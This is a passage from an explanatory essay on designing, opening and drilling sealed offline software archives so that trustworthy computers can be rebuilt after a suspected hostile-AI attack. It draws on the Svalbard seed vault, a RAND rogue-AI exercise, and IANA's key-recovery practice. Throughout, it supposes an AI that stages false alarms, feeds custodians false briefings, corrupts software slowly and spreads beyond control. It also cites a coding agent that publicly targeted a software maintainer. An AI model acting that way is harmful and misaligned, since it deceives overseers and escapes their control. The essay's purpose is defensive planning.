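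In **Step 4**, custodians send discs and a few machines to other sites so that those sites can keep their own vaults shut. This also gives the attacker many more places to study the same software. Each receiving site should agree to take part and check the discs against its own printed list. The first site could supply two neighbours and wait a week before supplying anyone else. If either reports an unexplained change, all the sites should stop installing the software until engineers find the cause. Custodians can still pause, but resealing the archive would serve no useful purpose because its contents are already in use at several sites.

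### How an early step tests the alarm

The evidence from steps 1 and 2 can support or undermine the alarm that started them. The earlier alarm raises a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to 9%, which is enough for step 1. Suppose the tests with the released equipment detect 90% of real compromises and give a false alarm in 10% of other cases. A positive result raises the probability to 47%, and the custodians can open one copy in the isolated room. A negative result lowers it to 1.1%, below the 2% threshold, so the custodians return the equipment.

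If the comparison in the isolated room is equally reliable, another positive result raises the probability from 47% to 89%, above the threshold for every step. A negative result lowers it back to 9%, just under the 10% that justifies having a copy open. In that case, the custodians should reseal the discs but keep the test equipment out, and try again on different machines.

Only 1% of false alarms would pass both tests, so an attacker who staged a false alarm would usually expose much less of the archive than it hoped. But 19% of real compromises would also fail at least one test. A negative result should therefore pause the opening rather than end it, and the engineers should test again after a fixed time.

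These figures hold only if the two tests are independent. Different people should therefore prepare the reference values and the compiler, and the engineers in the isolated room should choose new machines to compare.

The tests can also change E. Suppose step 3 gives the custodians good reason to think the attacker has gone. Supplying other sites unnecessarily might then do 10 units of harm instead of 60, and the threshold would drop from 60% to 20%.

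### The seeds that came back to Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault has already released seeds in stages and then been restocked. It stores spare seeds for genebanks, which preserve crop varieties for breeders and researchers. By October 2026 it held more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 genebanks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

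Each genebank still owns what it deposits. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* allows a depositor to withdraw any of its seeds at any time by sending a written notice that names the boxes. The ministry then has up to a year to return them. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal and Guarino, 2018) explains that depositors can get seeds back if they have lost their own or can't reach them, but the agreement doesn't require them to prove either. Nobody else can take the seeds without the depositor's instructions.

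ICARDA, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, was the first genebank to use this right. Its main collection was near Aleppo in Syria, and it sent more than 116,000 samples to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, the last of them during the war. In 2015 the originals were still in safe storage, according to ICARDA, but staff could no longer grow fresh seed from them or send any to breeders. ICARDA acted because it could no longer use its collection. The failed rebuild test is similar, since a region may have plenty of intact computers that nobody can safely use.

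ICARDA took back 38,073 samples from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in September 2015. Its staff in Lebanon and Morocco sowed them that November and harvested new seed in 2016. In February 2017, about 14,000 packets of the regrown seed went into the vault, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *New seeds from Syria to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2017). This was the first time anyone had replaced seeds retrieved from the vault.

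The second withdrawal, in 2017, was larger. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* puts it at 54,354 samples, though the Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn from Seed Vault* (2017) gives 52,451. In 2019 ICARDA withdrew the last 24,049 samples of its original deposit. By then it had returned tens of thousands of fresh samples, and CGIAR's *Svalbard ‘doomsday’ vault receives additional ICARDA seed samples* reports that it had 100,931 in the vault by February 2022.

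ICARDA took the seeds out in parts, which let it check the first ones before it relied on the rest. One of its curators told the Crop Trust that the 2015 withdrawal had proved the seeds were still viable. The withdrawal also revealed a gap in the vault's preparations, of a kind that an archive's custodians would not want to discover during an attack. Nobody had withdrawn anything since the vault opened in 2008, and its operator had to develop new routines for the seed database, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2015*. Together with some server problems, this left the public catalogue partly out of date for short periods.

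The comparison fails because nobody can make wheat more vulnerable by finding out which boxes have left Svalbard. ICARDA's withdrawals also did not weaken the other genebanks' seeds, so ICARDA could reasonably decide alone, talk to the press and wait months for its boxes. An archive's custodians can replace a disc much faster than ICARDA could regrow a packet of a few hundred seeds, but they have to consider what an adversary could learn from a withdrawal and how that could affect the nine other sites with the same contents.

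### Resealing and dividing the contents

Resealing a copy protects it from further handling but doesn't fully restore its trustworthiness. A disc that engineers handled during a suspected attack is no longer strictly known-good, because it was last sealed after the compromise may have begun. Custodians should put it in a new numbered bag with a list of everyone who entered the room, and use it first at the next opening so that the untouched copies remain available for comparison. The people who opened the disc should not be the only ones who vouch for it. At Svalbard, the vault's managers need the depositor's agreement to reseal a damaged box, and an archive could require a partner region's agreement in the same way.

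Dividing a site's contents allows some of them to be resealed before anyone has seen the rest. The builders could encrypt the files for each step with a separate key and split each key among the custodians using Shamir's method. Any three of the seven custodians could recover the key for step 2, which would unlock a small compiler and one operating system. Four would be needed to recover the key for step 3, which would unlock networking and control software. The second region would hold part of the key for step 4, which would unlock everything needed to equip other sites. Knowing one key would reveal nothing about the others, but an attacker who identified the compiler might guess some of what the builders chose to go with it.

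Physical stock is harder to divide without duplicating equipment. If a disc drive has an 80% chance of working after years in storage, a site needs three to be 99% sure that at least one will work. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each have their own sealed compartment with drives inside, the site needs nine, and the ten sites need 90 instead of 30. Custodians could avoid most of the extra drives by carrying a drive forward from one step to the next, as long as it has never left the isolated room. Under the seed vault's agreement, seeds for germination tests go in separate boxes, so a test doesn't disturb the main deposit. An archive could likewise keep one small test set apart, without duplicating everything else.

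The builders can also put different contents at different sites, as in the earlier suggestion of two operating systems for five sites each. With five versions at two sites each, one opening would expose the contents of two sites instead of ten. However, the builders would have five times as much software to check, and each version would be easier to lose. If each site independently has a 20% chance of being out of reach, the chance of losing both copies of a given version is 4%, compared with about 1 in 10 million for losing all ten identical copies. A region that lost its version could borrow another, but its engineers would never have practised with it. Two or three versions are probably enough for ten sites.

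### What can go wrong with stages

The most obvious objection is that stages take time. If the first three steps take 3, 7 and 14 days, other sites receive nothing for 24 days. The region itself waits much less, because its pumping station can have clean computers from about day 10. Checking discs and preparing machines would take some of those ten days under any rule. Custodians can shorten the wait by setting out for the vault when step 1 begins. Each step should have a time limit, after which the custodians vote on the evidence they have. NIST accepts that an attacker's deadline, as in a ransomware case, can force people to start recovery with incomplete information.

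The custodians can sometimes skip further testing of the alarm and go straight to the isolated room. If the rebuild teams almost never fail in drills, a failed rebuild test could by itself raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to as much as 75%, above all four thresholds, so more testing would be unlikely to change the decision. The custodians should still use the room, because it also protects against a faulty disc and an attacker who is still active.

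Opening the archive in four steps may also warn the attacker, because it gives the attacker more to notice than a single step would. NIST cautions that if recovery starts before investigators know how far an intruder has got, the intruder may notice and change tactics, which could defeat the recovery. Custodians can partly hide step 1 by making it look routine, for example by having engineers borrow and return the test equipment every month. In 2017 ICARDA delivered new seeds and collected old ones on the same visit, and custodians could similarly combine a real withdrawal with a scheduled delivery if the date is close enough. They should also avoid publicity, which rose sharply after ICARDA's first withdrawal, according to NordGen. None of this can hide a pumping station that starts working again, so planners have to assume that the attacker will know about step 3.

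The hardest problem is momentum. After people have travelled to a vault, opened a copy and built six machines, stopping can feel like a waste, and each further step looks small compared with what they have already done. ICARDA's withdrawals, which grew from a third of its deposit to all of it in four years, are poor evidence of this because it needed the seeds and had little reason to stop. Custodians will often have a reason. The rule should therefore require them to reseal the archive after steps 1 and 2 unless a new vote approves the next step, and they should write down the conditions for stopping before they start. The second region's panel also helps at step 4, because its members have put no work into the earlier steps.

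Past losses should affect the next decision only to the extent that they reduce what it newly exposes, as when the software has already leaked from the isolated room before other sites are supplied. If half of the 60 units of harm had already happened, E would be 30 and the threshold for step 4 would fall from 60% to 43%. But this gives an attacker a reason to fake a leak, or cause a small one, to get the rest of the archive released. Custodians should therefore lower the threshold only if the second region's engineers confirm what leaked.

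## Testing the rule before it is needed

An archive may stay shut for decades, so custodians can't wait for experience to reveal the faults in their rule and have to test it using exercises, past incidents and drills. These can expose a bad rule, but they are all easier than a real AI attack, so passing them is weaker evidence that a rule is good.

### A role-played AI attack

The closest thing to a public rehearsal is a set of exercises by RAND, a US research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, in which a total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players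 learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, but they thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

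A failed rebuild test is a good trigger for opening an archive, because engineers can run the test without knowing who attacked. Releasing printed reference values and test equipment is also fairly safe whoever is responsible, but opening the whole archive is not.

In all four runs, players wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care, and a plan, made before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems. All four groups recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination, but only one pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network. If experienced people can overlook this in a discussion, custodians should hold some drills without telephones.

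Four runs are too few to show how often real officials would make the same choices. Even if the runs were a random sample, a point raised in one of the four might come up in anywhere from about 1% to 81% of such meetings. They were not a random sample, since RAND chose participants partly for their interest in AI, and about two-thirds were analysts rather than current or former officials. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. No opponent reacted to the players' decisions, and the second turn established who was responsible, which custodians might never find out. The players only made recommendations, so the exercises don't show whether their plans would have worked.

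RAND may give players ready-made plans to criticise in later runs. Custodians could do the same with a draft of their rule.

### Ten incidents on paper

Custodians can also test a rule on past events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* with their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Its eight criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, whether it is of a kind that always needs immediate action, whether it belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether the harm is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. The possible results are to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard the incident.

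| Category | Incident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | State-sponsored espionage using AI | Escalate |
| Manipulation | Sexualised deepfakes, a Russian influence campaign, and false material planted in AI training data | Escalate (all three) |
| Psychological harm | Signs of mental illness among chatbot users | Escalate |
| Multiple agents | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
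| Loss of control | Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military | AI used to choose targets | Discard |
| Public safety | Alleged failure to warn the authorities about a chatbot user who later carried out a shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part. It caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm only because it lets assessors group many small events. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that make a framework miss incidents, with examples mostly from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. All four could affect an archive's trigger.

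The first is waiting for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A trigger that waited for a hospital to close would have the same fault. Using a failed rebuild test as the trigger avoids this, because a region can lose the ability to make clean computers before its services break down. Gomez and colleagues prefer rules like the WHO's, under which countries must report any case of smallpox. Similarly, two unexplained firmware mismatches could automatically require custodians to run a rebuild test, though not to open an archive.

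Another mistake is to judge each incident alone. Ten regions might each dismiss an odd failure, though the ten failures together would be alarming. The EU avoids this by requiring financial firms to judge computer incidents together when they share a root cause. Custodians should do the same, after checking that the reports don't all depend on one network.

Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. The AI Act refers to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but developers have no agreed way to measure such breaches. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but exclude moderately serious incidents. For an archive, "trustworthy computer" means little until the rule lists which fingerprints must match. A ten-day limit for the rebuild test is easy to check, but it would fail a region that could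 have succeeded on day eleven.

The last pattern is looking for separate events when the harm is continuous, which also affects the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested. An attacker that corrupts a region's software slowly may never cause an event that sets off an alarm. The suggested remedy is to measure what is normal and act on an unusual change. Suppose engineers rebuild 50 software packages each month, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing to match for ordinary reasons. Five or more failures would happen by chance in about one month in 300, so custodians could start a full rebuild test whenever they see that many. They should keep the original 2% as the standard, because a patient attacker could otherwise gradually raise the failure rate that engineers regard as normal.

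The study is useful for finding faults in a framework, but it doesn't measure how often one would fail. The researchers chose the ten incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgments. Nobody in these incidents was trying to trigger the framework, so the results provide little evidence about how it would respond to staged alarms.

Custodians could copy the method's practice of changing one fact at a time until the answer changes. Under the sample trigger, the archive would stay shut for the July 2026 break-in because Hugging Face could rebuild its machines. Reviewers could then suppose that the substituted software image had reached every region, or that somebody had lost the printed fingerprints. If two people apply the rule separately and disagree about one of these cases, the rule's wording needs work.

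### Recovery shares that nobody has needed

If people never use part of the rule, it can fail without anyone noticing. The officers who help sign with the internet's root key use their smart cards regularly, but the seven people who hold recovery shares have never had to restore the key. For IANA's required yearly check, they sign an attestation and, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, typically send a photograph of their share with a secret phrase that IANA supplies.

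The phrase makes it hard to reuse an old photograph. But the check doesn't show that the card still works, that five holders could reach the site in time, or that their cards would unlock the backup. AI can also produce a convincing fake photograph, so an archive's inspectors should see each card in person.

The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held one of the shares until his death in April 2021. At ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Davies said that IANA had no emergency contact for him, and that neither IANA nor his family knew where he had kept the share. Tracing it to a safe deposit box in New York took months. It was still in its sealed bag from 2010.

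Davies told the workshop that recovery needed four of the seven shares, but IANA's policy requires five. If one share is missing and each of the other six holders has an 80% chance of being reachable, the chance of gathering four shares is 90%, but the chance of gathering five is only 66%. Davies also noted that the backups were in the same buildings as the devices they were supposed to replace, so a disaster that destroyed the devices would probably destroy the backups too.

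IANA has since dealt with some of these problems. The agenda for its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) included reissuing the recovery credentials and replacing two holders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* now asks holders to bring in their cards for testing or updating about every five years, and to be ready for an emergency ceremony at 48 to 72 hours' notice. However, in *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), ICANN planned to keep the new backups in the equipment safes, as before.

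Audits can miss such gaps because they mainly show whether people follow a procedure. Custodians also need to know whether the procedure works. IANA (2026) reports that the root key has passed sixteen outside audits in a row without exceptions. Those audits cover the year of the search for Kaminsky's share.

Exercises have revealed more. IANA's *Contingency and Continuity of Operations Plan Test Report* (2023) found gaps in emergency contacts for suppliers and recommended aligning the thresholds for activating the plan with other documents. In December 2024, IANA's staff practised holding key ceremonies under time pressure. Verisign took part and helped expose assumptions about what the recovery process could do, according to IANA's *Contingency and Continuity of Operations Plan Test Report* (2025), which also recommended bringing back outside facilitators. An archive's drills should similarly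 include people who did not write the rule.

### Four drills for an archive

Custodians at the ten sites could test most of their rule with four drills.

**Reaching a quorum without normal communications.** A messenger gives two of the custodians a sealed note on a date none of them knows in advance. They have to alert the other five and get to the meeting place without telephones, email or online maps. The organiser can draw lots to declare a road closed or a train cancelled.

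The custodians can practise on planted alarms. A separate team prepares folders of evidence, about half describing a real compromise and half a false alarm, and seals the answers in envelopes. Some false alarms should come from several instruments on one network, and the evidence for some real compromises should look normal at first. Each custodian writes down the probability that the compromise is real before the group discusses the evidence and votes. The organiser should give them a realistic starting probability, so that they don't learn to expect half of all alarms to be real. The evidence must stay on paper, away from the live instruments.

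When the builders seal the archive, they make one extra copy for practice. Engineers who did not help build the archive then try to produce a working computer in an isolated room, using only that copy, the same type of equipment that is in storage, and the printed instructions. The teams that would run the rebuild test in an emergency need separate practice with their own reference system.

**Losing custodians.** The organiser draws two custodians' names and declares them dead. The others have to find the missing custodians' shares, bring in successors and recover a key. They should use a practice key, split in the same way as the real one, because combining the real shares would expose the real key. At the 2021 workshop, Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, suggested that holders record where they keep their shares in an encrypted note that can be read only if several people cooperate.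 This drill could test such a note.

| Drill | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quorum | Hours until the third, fourth and fifth custodians arrive, and why anyone failed to come |
| Planted alarms | Votes to open on false alarms, votes to stay shut in real emergencies, and each person's written probability |
| Rebuild | Hours to the first matching build, missing parts, and every question the instructions didn't answer |
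| Lost custodians | Days to replace each person, shares recovered, and how many more losses the site could survive |

Drills can also reveal the custodians to a watching attacker, so organisers should vary the meeting places and hold some drills alongside ordinary events. Frequent drills may also make people slow to take a real alarm seriously. With four surprise drills a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real compromise each month, there would be about 333 drills for every real emergency. Custodians should therefore act as if every alarm is real until the organiser meets them in person at the vault door and ends the drill.

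Afterwards, the participants should write down what went wrong, who will fix it and by when. ICANN's *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* are a good model because they include awkward questions, such as what purpose a smart card's PIN serves if the ceremony script prints it. ICANN can publish its notes, but custodians should circulate theirs on paper among people who need them, because a list of unfixed faults would help an attacker.

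### How little a few drills prove

Suppose the custodians hold 20 drills and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 successful drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. For n drills without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

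| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A site that holds four drills a year needs five years to reach 20. If one of the 20 fails, the limit rises to about 22%. If custodians then change the procedure, they can't add new drills to the old count, because the earlier drills tested the old version. Ten sites could combine their results and reach 40 drills in a year, for a limit of 7%, but only if the sites are much alike, because the combined results could hide one badly prepared site among nine good ones.

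Testing each step of an opening separately reveals less than testing the whole process. An opening might have four steps, such as gathering a quorum, judging the evidence, recovering the key and rebuilding a computer. If each has succeeded in 20 separate drills, each could still fail up to 14% of the time. In the worst case, all four would work together only 55% of the time (0.86⁴). It is unlikely that every step is that unreliable, but 20 successful drills of the complete process would be stronger evidence that it works. Custodians should therefore run the whole sequence occasionally, even though it takes more time.

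A few drills are still worth holding because they are likely to reveal large faults. If a procedure fails half the time, five drills have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure.

However, drills cannot confirm very low error rates. The earlier likelihood ratio of 1,111 would require custodians to vote to open on fewer than 0.09% of false alarms, and showing this directly would take more than 3,300 drills without a mistake. Custodians have to build that confidence from independent tests instead, and accept that it depends on the tests being independent.

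The people who prepare the false alarms are also likely to be less skilled at deception than a hostile AI. Crocker pointed out that the root key's operators have more than ten years of data on absent key holders but none that could show how likely the holders are to collude. The quorum drill similarly measures how many custodians can be reached, but they still have to guess how many of them an attacker could corrupt.

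### Keeping changes out of an attacker's hands

Drills will show that parts of the rule need changing, but an attacker that can't satisfy the rule may try to rewrite it. Suppose four of seven custodians must approve an opening, but three can amend the rule. Those three could lower the quorum to three and then open the archive. Amending the rule should therefore take more approvals than opening the archive. This is practical before an attack, when custodians who get too few approvals at one meeting can just schedule another.

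The committee responsible for IANA's root-key policy reviews it at least once a year and must approve every change or exception. According to the revision log at the end of the document, IANA changed the policy on 7 April 2020, during the pandemic and about two weeks before a planned ceremony, so that staff could prepare extra signatures in advance. The November revision specified which managers had to approve preparing them.

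The change was sensible and helped keep the service running. However, during an AI attack, the people approving an urgent amendment might be relying on a false briefing. Custodians should therefore freeze the trigger, the standard of evidence, the quorum and the default from the first serious alarm until the emergency is over. The freeze has to block changes that tighten the rules as well as those that loosen them, because an attacker might want the archive to stay shut. Custodians could still change practical details such as the meeting place. They would be stuck with any fault in the frozen rules that they had not found beforehand, which is another reason to hold drills.

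In the ten-site example, a committee of one non-custodian from each region could propose amendments. At least eight sites would have to approve an amendment, each with the in-person votes of five of its seven custodians. The change would take effect after 90 days, so that people had time to notice a mistake or learn that a voter had been threatened. Every site would keep a signed paper copy. Because a compromised computer could alter a number before printing, two people would read the old and new versions aloud and compare them word by word. If the copies at different sites disagreed, the previous version would remain in force.

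### A checklist for an outside reviewer

The reviewer should not be a custodian, have helped write the rule or work for a company that supplies the archive. The reviewer needs to see the drill records and the complete rule, including any secret parts, but does not need a key share or the archive's contents.

| Question | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|
| Is the trigger clear? | Two people who apply it separately to ten written cases reach the same answers |
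| Can it work before services collapse? | No condition requires deaths, closures or other confirmed harm |
| Can it detect a slow or scattered attack? | Sites combine related failures and compare them with a fixed record of what is normal |
| Can people check the evidence without suspect computers? | A named person, tool and paper record for every measurement |
| Can the custodians meet? | Recorded times from surprise drills without telephones, including the failures |
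| Do the key shares work? | An inspection in person every year, and a test of every share's card or other medium within the last five years |
| Could one disaster destroy both an item and its backup? | Separate locations for each |
| Can strangers use the archive? | A successful rebuild by engineers who did not help create it |
| How reliable is the whole process? | The number of complete drills since the last major change, the failures, and the highest failure rate they still allow |
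| Who may change the rule? | A named body separate from the custodians, and more approvals than an opening requires |
| Could an attacker slip in a change? | Approval in person, a waiting period, matching paper copies, and a freeze during emergencies |
| Does anyone act on the findings? | A person and a deadline for each fault, and a repeat drill after each repair |
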